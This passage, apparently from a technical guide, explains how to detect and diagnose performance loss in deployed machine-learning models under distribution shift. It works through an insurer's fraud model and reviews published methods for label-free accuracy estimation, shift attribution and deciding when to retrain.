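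The fraud rate has doubled, and accuracy is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 95% = 85%. If the assumption holds, a single day's claims are enough to estimate accuracy with a standard error of about half a point, not counting the uncertainty in the validation rates. The standard error from a month of audits is 1.2 points. For a model that flags honest and fraudulent claims at nearly the same rate, the divisor would be close to zero and the estimate would be useless.

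The insurer has to know which assumption to make. Suppose it looks only at the flags, and covariate shift caused the rise from 18% to 31%. At validation, 77.8% of flagged claims were fraudulent and 92.7% of passed claims were honest. If those rates still hold, accuracy is 0.31 × 77.8% + 0.69 × 92.7% = 88%. The same flags give an estimate of 85% under one assumption and 88% under the other, and the insurer's floor lies between the two. Garg and colleagues used a similar example to show that no single method can be right for both kinds of shift.

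### Agreement between two models

Yiding Jiang and colleagues proposed another estimate in 2021. The insurer trains a second model on the same data with a different random starting point. The estimated error rate is the share of new claims on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 140 of 1,000 claims, the estimated accuracy is 86%.

This might work because two models can disagree as often as one of them is wrong. Suppose we train many such models, 90% of them pass a certain kind of claim, and 90% of claims of that kind are honest. A randomly chosen model is then wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and two randomly chosen models disagree with the same probability. The method requires the share of models that pass a kind of claim to match the share of those claims that are honest in the new data, which is another form of calibration. If both models make the same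 mistake, as they would on the false windscreen bills, they agree and the method misses the error.

### How accurate the estimates were

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on a wide range of shifted data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The importance weights came only from the model's confidence. The researchers first applied temperature scaling, a correction for overconfidence that divides the model's raw scores by a constant fitted on validation data.

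| New data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from new collections | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 10.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 11.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
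| Animals, new subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

ATC did best in every row, but its typical error was often close to the insurer's 3-point tolerance. It was off by 7.1 points on the online comments, which are probably the closest match to the insurer's task because the model makes a yes-or-no decision about whether each comment is toxic. On animals of new subtypes, such as a breed of dog missing from the training data, it was off by 14.5 points. An insurer that starts receiving a new kind of claim could also expect large errors.

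Average confidence depended heavily on temperature scaling. Without it, the error in estimated accuracy on satellite images was 33.5 points. Temperature scaling has no effect on ATC for a model with two possible answers, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged.

Guillory and colleagues found that a model's confidence predicted its accuracy better than the distances in the previous section did. They used artificially corrupted photographs to fit regressions that predicted the loss of accuracy from distances such as maximum mean discrepancy. On natural changes, such as sketches and video frames, these regressions did worse than average confidence alone. A regression on the difference in average confidence between the original and shifted data cut the prediction error by nearly half.

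Later work found cases where confidence tracks accuracy poorly. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, corrupted test images in 95 ways and measured how much of the variation in accuracy each estimate explained in a straight-line fit. ATC explained an average of 92% on general photographs and 73% on photographs of bird species. For one of the three bird models, ATC explained only 35%, average confidence 30%, and difference of confidences 31%.

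Their alternative also measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over the classes, because a classifier that performs poorly tends to put most cases into a few classes. It explained 99% of the variation for the same bird model, but it suits data where the classes are about equally common. For the insurer, a change in the fraud rate would alter the spread of predictions for reasons largely unrelated to the model's performance. Deng and colleagues report reasonable estimates under moderate imbalance and treat severe imbalance as a limitation.

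Another score, the gradient norm, measures how much one training step on the new data would change the model's final layer. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, report better results than eight competing methods on 11 benchmarks. The score only correlates with accuracy, so an operator would need labelled data from earlier shifts to convert it into an accuracy percentage.

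An estimator with good average results can also be least reliable when the model's accuracy is low, which is when the insurer most needs a warning. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier estimators usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as true accuracy fell.

An estimate of 84% is therefore a better reason to audit more claims than to retrain. Telling 84% accuracy from 90% takes about 180 random audits, by the sample-size formula given earlier. That is nine days at the usual rate, or less with extra auditors.

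### Looking for models that disagree

The two models in Jiang's method disagree only by chance, whereas a newer family of methods deliberately searches for models that fit the old outcomes but contradict the deployed model. Such models have little room to disagree with it on new claims that resemble old ones. When new claims are unlike the old ones, very different models can fit the old data equally well, so the deployed model's decisions on those claims have less support.

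Detectron, which Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Rahul Krishnan published in 2023, turns this into an alarm. It trains further models to stay correct on the old data while disagreeing with the deployed model on a small batch of new cases. It then does the same with a batch of old cases that were not used in training. If the further models disagree with the deployed one much more often on the new batch, Detectron raises an alarm.

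Rosenfeld and Garg used the same idea to put an upper limit on the error rate. For the deployed model h and any other model h′, which they call a critic, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data

If h′ were the truth itself, disagreeing with it would mean being wrong, and Δ would be exactly the rise in the error rate. The truth is unknown, so they search for the critic with the largest discrepancy they can find, and assume that the true rise is no larger. With n_old old cases, n_new new ones and an accepted failure probability δ, the limit is

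error_new ≤ error_old + Δ(h, h′) + √( (n_old + 4n_new) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_old · n_new) )

where the first two terms on the right are measured on the samples. Suppose the insurer's best critic disagrees with the model on 3% of 2,000 validation claims and 10% of today's 1,000 claims. The discrepancy is 7 points. With δ = 5% the last term is 6.7 points, so the error rate is at most 10% + 7% + 6.7% = 23.7%, and accuracy is at least 76%.

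This bound is too loose for a tolerance of 3 points. Even if the discrepancy were zero, the limit would be 16.7%, above the 13% the insurer accepts. Reducing the last term to 3 points would take about 8,300 old and 8,300 new claims. The bound is more useful for ruling out a collapse in accuracy.

The result also depends on which critics are allowed. A critic could copy the insurer's model but flag every claim filed through the phone app. When the app's share of claims rises from 10% to 90%, this critic's disagreement with the model rises from 8% to 74%, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict critics to linear rules on the deployed network's learned features or its outputs. If the network has learned to ignore how a claim was filed, such critics probably can't use that information.

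They report that the bound held "effectively 100% of the time" on many image datasets, including some where accuracy fell by up to 70%. The few violations all involved one type of learned representation. This is good evidence for image classifiers, but the bound still needs the assumption, which is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error. The method also assumes that a single true rule covers old and new data. In the example of flipped outcomes, the inputs don't change, so every critic has a discrepancy of zero even though the error rate rises by 80 points.

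### D3M and the hospital data

Detectron needs the training data and a round of further training for every check. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a three-step method that avoids both.

1. Train the model with a final layer that learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single value for each. The model's decision is the one that the average of these versions favours.
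2. Draw a batch of old cases that the model hasn't seen, and make 5,000 random sets of predictions from the range. Record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's own decisions. Repeat with 1,000 batches to learn how high this maximum usually is.
3. Do the same with an equally large batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if the maximum is in the top 10% of the values recorded for old data.

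Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, a re-collected set of small photographs, and tissue slides from another hospital. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm when set to a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| New data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
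| Heart patients | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Heart patients | Classifier telling old from new | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Photographs | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Photographs | Classifier telling old from new | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Tissue slides | Classifier telling old from new | 11% | 59% | 59% |

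Detectron did better than D3M in most of these comparisons, though D3M needs less computation after deployment. With 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99% of the changes in all three datasets. The insurer receives that many claims in a few hours.

These rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the harmful changes, which an operator can't do for a change that hasn't happened. They also repeated training until they had ten runs with false-alarm rates below 10% on old data, and kept only those. An operator could apply that check too, but results varied widely even among the runs that passed. For heart patients with 50 cases, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points.

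All three changes were harmful, so the table can't show whether D3M also flags harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model used about 900 features to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, and D3M checked batches of 200 patients.

In one experiment, the model was trained on patients admitted before 2018 and tested on each half-year up to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms at a nominal rate of 5%, fewer than the methods it was compared with. This is the most useful result for the insurer, because the data changed naturally over four years and the right response was to leave the model unchanged.

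In the other experiment, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. The share who died was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the change. The experiment therefore shows that D3M can react to a large harmful shift, but not that it does so better than a simple comparison of inputs. (An appendix describes the change over time as the harmful one and the change in age as harmless, which contradicts the main results and is probably a slip.)

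The theory behind D3M gives only limited protection against false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues prove that false alarms stay close to the chosen rate when a shift is not "deteriorating". They call a shift deteriorating if some model that does well on the old data disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data. Such disagreement casts doubt on the deployed model's decisions, but they may still be right, so the proof does not rule out frequent alarms when accuracy has not fallen.

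The D3M paper offers a lemma meant to connect disagreement with a real loss of accuracy. The lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new data. But disagreement between the two models is an event, so its probability, like the error rate, can't rise by more than that distance. The condition therefore can't be met if the inputs have shifted at all. The hospital results suggest that D3M often ignores harmless change in practice, but the proof doesn't establish this.

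The reverse argument, from a fall in accuracy to a rise in disagreement, is sounder. If accuracy falls while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, the true rule must disagree with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old. At least one of the models considered therefore disagrees more, assuming the true rule is among them. Even then, D3M can miss the fall, because its alarm compares the largest disagreement on old data with the largest on new data, and these may come from different models. If the deployed model was already poor, the maximum on old data may be so high that the maximum on new data doesn't exceed it, and a larger batch won't help.

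### Predicting the model's mistakes

A second model can also learn to predict the first model's errors directly. This may be easier than predicting fraud, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of claim that the first tends to get wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley et al., 2024) describes an alarm based on this idea.

One method trains a second model on labelled cases to estimate the size of the deployed model's error. It sets a cut-off so that most cases with estimates above it actually have large errors. After deployment, it tracks the share of new cases above the cut-off, using confidence bounds like those of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which remain valid even when the share is checked continually.

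Suppose the insurer's second model marks 80 of 1,000 old claims as probable errors by the first model. Of these, 64 are errors and 16 are false discoveries. The second model catches 64 of the 100 errors that the first model makes on the old claims. Later it marks 150 of 1,000 new claims. If there are still no more than 16 false discoveries, the first model has made at least 134 errors. Ignoring sampling error, its error rate is then at least 13.4%, above the insurer's limit of 13%.

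The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the rate of false discoveries doesn't rise above its old level. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this condition always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests. A big storm could violate it for the insurer. If the second model has learned to mark large home claims as likely mistakes by the first model, it might mark hundreds of honest storm claims that the first model judges correctly, and cause a false alarm.

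The second model also misses errors. It catches only 64% of them, so the true error rate would have to reach about 20% before it marked 130 real errors per 1,000 claims. A smaller but still harmful rise would go unnoticed unless the second model happened to be better at detecting the new errors. It would miss the windscreen fraud entirely, because the first model had always been right about windscreen claims.

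Amoukou and colleagues tested the second model on four tabular datasets covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. Such data resemble insurance claims more than photographs do. For each feature, the researchers removed most of the training cases with high values, low values or one category, then gradually brought them back as new data. The second model predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of their variation, but it separated large errors from small ones fairly well. Among the cases it marked as large errors, false discoveries made up less than 20% in the old data and almost always less than 25% in the new data, though they sometimes reached 40%. It caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors.

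The design of these experiments suits the method. The first model did badly on groups it had rarely seen, and the shift consisted of more cases from those groups. The old data still contained some examples of most of these groups, so the second model could learn from them. The alarm also tracks a running average, so it responds with the delay described earlier.

### Monitoring the reasons for a prediction

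A feature attribution measures how much one input pushed a prediction up or down. For a claim scored at 60%, the age of the policy might have added 25 points and the claim amount 15 to an average score of 20%. In the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes comparing these attributions instead of the inputs. A classifier is trained to distinguish the attributions of new cases from those of old ones, and its success measures what he calls explanation shift.

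The insurer's model ignores how a claim was filed, so that feature's attribution is zero before and after the switch to the phone app. The classifier therefore finds no difference, whereas a test on raw inputs would. Attributions can also reveal changes that don't appear in the scores. If the age of the policy starts to push scores up while the claim amount pushes them down equally, the attributions change but the scores stay the same.

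Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift is a more sensitive indicator of changes in a model's behaviour than shifts in the data. But explanation shift, like a change in the scores, can accompany higher accuracy as well as lower, for example when the fraud rate halves. The insurer can treat it as a sign of harm only by assuming that the model is less accurate when it relies on its inputs in unfamiliar ways. Attributions depend only on the model and the claim forms, so they would also stay the same if every outcome flipped.

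## Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose the currency fault sets off an alarm and the insurer, instead of repairing the software, retrains the model on a month of amounts recorded in cents. The model learns that 40,000 is an ordinary amount for a small repair, and accuracy recovers. When a programmer later fixes the software, a claim for 400 euros reaches the model as 400 again. In the retraining data that figure meant four euros, so accuracy falls a second time.

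A fault is worse when it affects only some of the records. If only half the insurer's offices send amounts in cents, a claim recorded as 40,000 could be for 400 or for 40,000. Retraining can't separate the two unless another field shows which office sent the claim.

A fault can also look exactly like a real change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. If recorded listening drops because subscribers are listening less, more of them will leave, and the service may need to retrain its model. But recorded listening can also drop because of a failed join. A join matches subscribers to their listening records in another table, and when it fails, the software fills the gaps with zeros. In that case no more subscribers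 will leave than before, and the service should repair the join.

### Which signals move

The table shows how the insurer's signals usually respond to each cause.

| Cause | Error rate | Input distance | Accuracy estimated from confidence | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Rises if the model relies on the field | Jumps, often in one field or a few related ones | Can move either way | Often rise, but not if values are wrong instead of absent |
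| Covariate shift | Rises, falls or stays the same | Rises | Often moves the right way if the new claims resemble old ones | Usually steady |
| Label shift | Rises or falls | Rises | Moves, often by the wrong amount | Usually steady |
| Concept shift | Usually rises | Can stay the same | Can stay the same | Usually steady |
| Chance | Rises briefly | Little related change | Little related change | Steady |

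With the cents fault, the comparison of inputs raises an alarm on the first day for claim amounts only, and no values are missing. If the model treats large amounts as suspicious, it may now flag every claim and so be right only about the 200 in every 1,000 that are frauds. The auditors should then find about 16 errors in their 20 checks instead of 2. The model may also become more confident, so an accuracy estimate based on confidence could rise while actual accuracy falls to 20%. A real change in claims can also shift the amounts, but it would hardly multiply the median by 100 overnight. Comparing ten records with the original invoices would settle the question within an hour.

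The windscreen fraud changes only the error rate, so the main alternative explanation is chance. In 20 days of audits, the insurer should expect 40 errors if nothing has changed and 56 if the fraud is under way. The standard deviation is 6, so chance would rarely produce 56. The auditors can then check which claims the model got wrong. About 20 of the 400 audited claims concern windscreens, and the model has wrongly passed about 16 of them, compared with none before. The error rate on all other claims has not changed.

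Some causes produce the pattern listed in another row. After the failed join, many subscribers with a recorded zero are still active, so this group leaves less often than subscribers with a true zero used to. In the recorded data, this looks like concept shift. Leest and colleagues simulated both a real drop in listening and a failed join, and estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. They used importance weighting, which assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. When people really listened less, its estimates were off by 0.01 on average, while assuming no change at all would have been off by 0.12. When the join failed, importance weighting was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming no change.

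So it makes sense to rule out faults first. The checks are cheap, and every other diagnosis relies on correct records.

### Dividing a loss between inputs and relation

Several causes can act at once. Suppose that when the insurer takes over the rival's home policies, builders also begin to pad their bills in a way the model misses. Home claims rise from 20% to 60% of the total, and their error rate rises from 18% to 23%. The error rate on car claims stays at 8%. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 17%, and the insurer wants to know how much of this increase comes from the new mix of claims and how much from the padding.

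Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, answer this by comparing error rates on a shared mix of cases, made up mainly of kinds that are common in both the old and the new data. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new shares of claims of kind x, the shared mix gives each kind a weight proportional to

p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For car claims this is 0.8 × 0.4/1.2 = 0.267, and for home claims 0.2 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.15. Scaling these values to add up to 1 gives a shared mix of 64% car and 36% home claims.

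| Mix of claims | With the old error rates | With the new error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old (80% car, 20% home) | 10% | 11% |
| Shared (64% car, 36% home) | 11.6% | 13.4% |
| New (40% car, 60% home) | 14% | 17% |

The method splits the rise in error rate from 10% to 17% into three steps. Moving from the old mix to the shared mix, while keeping the old error rates, adds 1.6 points. Switching to the new error rates on the shared mix adds 1.8 points, and moving from the shared mix to the new mix adds 3.6. The changed inputs therefore account for 5.2 points of the rise, and the padding, which changed the relation, accounts for 1.8.

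The shared mix is necessary because some comparisons are impossible. If the rival had also insured boats, the insurer would have no old error rate for boat claims, so it couldn't tell whether they had become harder to predict. The shared mix would leave boat claims out, and their errors would count towards the last step, as a change in inputs.

In practice, claims have dozens of fields, so the weights come from a classifier trained to tell old claims from new ones. But the method also needs true outcomes from the new data. With 2,000 validation claims and 600 audits from one month, the standard error of the 1.8 points would be about 1.6 points, so the insurer could hardly tell the effect of padding from chance. With 30,000 ordinary outcomes from before the change and 30,000 from after it, the standard error would be about 0.3 points.

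Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. The researchers had left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. When they added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Whether a relation has changed therefore depends on which fields are recorded, and sometimes the best remedy is to add a field.

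In two further tests, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. When it contained nobody older, the method attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar cases, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but scarce, the method attributed more of the loss to familiar but harder cases, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These tests show that the method can identify a cause the researchers introduced, but an analyst who didn't know about the missing field would still have to guess that it was education.

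### Assigning the loss to separate mechanisms

The split between mix and padding depends on which change is counted first. If the mix changes first, the error rate rises from 10% to 14% and then to 17%, so the mix accounts for 4 points and the padding for 3. If the padding comes first, the error rate rises from 10% to 11% and then to 17%, so the mix accounts for 6 points and the padding for 1. The results differ because 2 of the 7 points occur only when home claims are both harder and more common.

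The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages over all possible orders. Here it gives the mix (4 + 6)/2 = 5 points and the padding (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply this rule to any number of mechanisms, such as the distribution of customers' ages or the way damage depends on the weather. The share of mechanism d is

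share(d) = average over all orders of (loss after d changes − loss just before d changes)

The shares always add up to the total change in loss. A mechanism that hasn't changed gets zero, and one whose change lowered the loss gets a negative share. Nobody observes data in which only some of the mechanisms have changed, so the method estimates the loss for each such combination by reweighting old cases. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 combinations, so with many mechanisms the method has to approximate the average.

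The method also requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. This graph is hard to obtain because data alone usually can't determine it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues construct two cases with the same rise in error but different correct attributions, because outcomes drive the inputs in one case and inputs drive the outcomes in the other. The insurer faced the same problem when 31% of claims were flagged and it had to decide whether the fraud rate or the mix of claims had changed.

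In their main example, a model trained on intensive-care patients in the Midwest predicts deaths in the South. Its Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to patients' ages. The researchers had removed older patients from the Midwestern data themselves, so age was certainly a cause, though nobody knows whether 29.5% is the right share. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data, as the diagnosis suggested, reduced the performance gap by 36.6%. It also worked better than retraining with the newest data, which included only 250 Southern cases.

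An average loss can also hide a small group whose loss is very large. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that first looks for such groups and then for the variables that explain their losses. An expert has to set the smallest group size and the smallest loss worth finding. If the insurer set the minimum group size at 10% of claims, a search for large losses could miss the windscreen fraud, which affects a group that makes up 5% of claims. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need a detailed causal graph and gives confidence intervals, but it still requires old and new data to cover the same kinds of cases.

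### Which kind of shift is most common

If one kind of shift caused most losses, the insurer could start its search there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used the method of Cai and colleagues to look for such a pattern in tabular data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers incomes, health insurance, house moves, taxi journeys and traffic accidents. In 169 pairs of old and new data, accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss. (The introduction gives 80%, without explaining the difference.)

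The table shows six examples from the benchmark, the last of them with a loss below 8 points.

| Prediction | Change | Loss of accuracy | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
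| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that tables leave out much of what determines the outcome, such as local economic conditions, whereas a photograph usually contains what someone needs to label it. This explanation fits the tumour images that Zhang, Singh and colleagues studied, where changed inputs caused most of the loss. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025), a later version of the benchmark paper, extends the comparison to eight datasets. It again finds changed relations most prevalent, and it finds that algorithms designed to be robust to shift do no better than ordinary ones.

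This evidence has limited relevance to the insurer because almost all of the shifts are between places, while the insurer's model stays in one place as time passes. In the only pair above that compares two dates, changed inputs caused most of the loss, and Liu and colleagues say that changed inputs were prominent only in shifts over time. But one dataset can't establish a rule for shifts over time. The safer conclusion is that an insurer that monitors only its inputs could miss a common cause of failure.

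Their method for locating a changed relation is useful in either case. It fits one model to the old outcomes and another to the new ones, both weighted towards the shared mix. It then trains a small decision tree to find where the two models disagree most. In the comparison of California with Puerto Rico, the tree picked out graduates in business and educational jobs. On the insurer's data, it would probably pick out windscreen claims once enough outcomes had arrived.

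### The veterans' risk score

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, looked for causes in a much larger system. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a logistic regression trained on 2016 data to rank over 5 million patients by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Among the highest-ranked tenth of patients, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. That meant about 18,000 more false positives, though overall accuracy hardly changed.

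To find inputs that might have caused the alarm, the researchers measured two things for each input. The standardised mean difference is the change in an input's average divided by its standard deviation. The odds ratio measures how strongly the input affects the model's prediction, with 1 meaning no effect. The insurer's case shows why both are needed. The switch to the phone app has a very large standardised difference, about 2.7, but an odds ratio of 1, so it can't affect the predictions.

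Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth, hospital admissions and blood tests. The researchers then retrained the model on the 2016 data, leaving out the suspected inputs either all at once or by type. Neither approach reduced the drift on any measure.

Their published counts suggest why. The share of flagged patients who have the outcome equals

(share of outcomes caught × outcome rate) / share of patients flagged

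The system always flags a tenth of patients, and it caught about 48% of the outcomes in both years. But the outcome rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, which alone would lower the share of flagged patients who had the outcome from 18.2% to 14.4%. That is nearly the whole decline, so removing inputs could hardly prevent it.

The timing also makes the suspected inputs a less likely cause. The largest one-year fall in the outcome rate, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the December 2018 scores and the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day period ended in March 2020. Most of the input shifts came later, between the 2019 and 2020 scores. The cause of the fall is still unknown, and Kolla and colleagues did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

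### Reproducing the problem on old cases

Except for comparing inputs, the methods above need outcomes from after the change. Leest and colleagues instead recreate the suspected problem on old cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose a failed join sets the number of previous claims to zero for half of the insurer's customers, at the same time as the takeover changes the mix of claims. The insurer would proceed as follows.

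1. Take the 2,000 validation claims and set previous claims to zero for a random half of them.
2. Reweight the claims so that the fields the fault didn't touch, such as the kind of policy, match today's mix.
3. Run the model on the altered claims and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the correct values but the same weights.

If accuracy is 82% with the fault and 86% without it, repairing the join should recover 4 points. The other 4 points of the drop from 90% come from the new mix, and no repair will recover them.

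Leest and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets with simulated faults, including failed joins, out-of-date records and changed units. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for faults that caused missing values.

| Data | Assuming no change | Reproducing only the new mix | Reproducing only the fault | Reproducing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
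| Streaming subscribers | 13.5 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both was also best across the other faults and metrics, with a few exceptions. On loan defaults, ordinary importance weighting came close, with an error of 1.8 points. Testing on the new mix instead of the old one also gave better estimates of the gain from a repair in every comparison.

A simulated twelve-week case shows why these estimates matter when deciding what to repair. In week 6, a join failed for a large share of subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. A less noticeable error in the payment types did the most harm. In week 12, updating stale listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

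Reweighting assumes that cases with the same unaffected fields still have the same outcomes, so the method can miss a drop in performance when those outcomes change. The estimate would stay at 90% despite the windscreen fraud, for example. In week 8 of the streaming case, performance dropped sharply as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, but the estimate did not show the drop. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly. Errors grew when some faults went unidentified, and the method has not yet been tested on real incidents in a working system.

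### Matching the response to the cause

Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Size seems a poor guide to choosing a response, for the same reason that it is a poor guide to harm. The cents fault causes an enormous shift but needs only a repair, while the windscreen fraud requires a new model even though it affects 4% of claims.

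Label shift usually needs only recalibration. When the fraud rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the odds of fraud on every claim rise by a factor of (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8) = 2.67. The insurer can multiply the model's odds by this number or, equivalently, keep the old scores and lower the threshold for flagging a claim from 50% to 27%. This requires a good estimate of the new fraud rate but no new training. Recalibration would not help the veterans' system as it stands, because that system always flags the top tenth of patients and recalibration doesn't change their ranking.

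If the cause is covariate shift, the insurer can retrain on its old claims, weighted to match the new mix. This helps if the original training gave too little weight to the cases that are now common, as in the census example. But if home claims are harder to judge from the form, the model may already be as accurate on them as the form allows. Accuracy would then stay near 86% after reweighting, and the insurer would need better information about homes.

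Concept shift calls for retraining on outcomes from after the change, provided that the gain justifies the cost and the model's own decisions haven't distorted those outcomes. Even then, retraining on the old fields may not fully restore accuracy. False windscreen bills look like honest ones in those fields, so a retrained model can do no better than flag all 50 windscreen claims a day. It would catch 40 false claims but also send investigators to 10 honest customers, bringing accuracy to 89%. Getting back to 90% requires a new field, such as the name of the garage.

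Sometimes the insurer should withdraw the model until it has a remedy. During the cents fault, the model is right 20% of the time, while paying every claim without a check would be right 80%of the time. The insurer can also withdraw the model from just one kind of claim, for example by sending all windscreen claims to investigators while it waits 30 days for the outcomes it needs to retrain.

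## Deciding whether and when to retrain

After the windscreen fraud, retraining could at best raise accuracy from 86% to 89%, which means 30 fewer errors a day. If an error costs the insurer 5 euros on average, the new model saves 150 euros a day. Suppose retraining costs 20,000 euros, mostly for the people who collect the data, train the model and check it. The insurer then breaks even after 133 days, if the gain lasts that long.

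The gain from retraining may not last. If the garages keep changing their methods and the gain halves every 60 days, the total savings will never exceed about 13,000 euros. Recovering 20,000 euros would require a half-life of at least 92 days. The gain could also grow if the old model would have kept getting worse.

The cost of an error strongly affects the result. Five euros is a deliberately low figure, and at 50 euros the insurer would break even in 13 days.

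Retraining also has to be a better choice than both doing nothing and the cheapest alternative. A simple rule that sends every windscreen claim to an investigator would also bring accuracy to 89%, at almost no development cost. Retraining would be worth 20,000 euros only if it also improved decisions on other claims.

### Retraining as an investment

Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, treat each update of a model as an investment and calculate its return:

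return on investment = gain / cost

The gain from retraining is the old model's total loss minus the new model's, over all the cases that arrive before the next update. The operator measures it by running the old model in parallel without acting on its predictions. If the insurer's new model makes 110 errors a day for 200 days and the old one would have made 140, the gain is 6,000 errors, or 30,000 euros at 5 euros each. Dividing this by the 20,000 euros that retraining cost gives a return of 1.5, and any return above 1 is a profit.

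Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that keeping a model up to date requires computing, data transfer and true outcomes, and that updates delay predictions. Some of these resources are needed even if the model never changes, because the operator has to store recent data and run detectors. In their example, a chemical plant's sensors can report every second. A model that learned from every reading would update about 30 million times a year, although changes that matter, such as a new supplier, might come once a year.

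Their own calculations set every cost except computing to zero. This is a strange choice for the chemical plant, where they say the scarcest resource is often the true values, which people measure by hand in a laboratory. The insurer would also spend more on people than on computing. The return also describes a retraining that has already happened, so a falling return is a reason to retrain less often, but it doesn't give a date for the next one.

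### The cost of a whole schedule

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare complete schedules instead of single retrainings. Let c be the cost of a retraining, e the cost of an error and N the number of predictions in each period. Over T periods with r retrainings, the total cost is

cost = eN × (α·r + sum of the error rates in periods 1 to T), where α = c/(eN)

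The error rate in each period is that of the most recently trained model. With monthly periods, the insurer has eN = 5 × 30,000 = 150,000 euros, so α = 20,000/150,000 = 0.133. Retraining therefore pays if the reductions in the monthly error rate add up to more than 13.3 percentage points. If the error rate is 3 points lower each month than it would be without retraining, this takes about four and a half months, the same 133 days.

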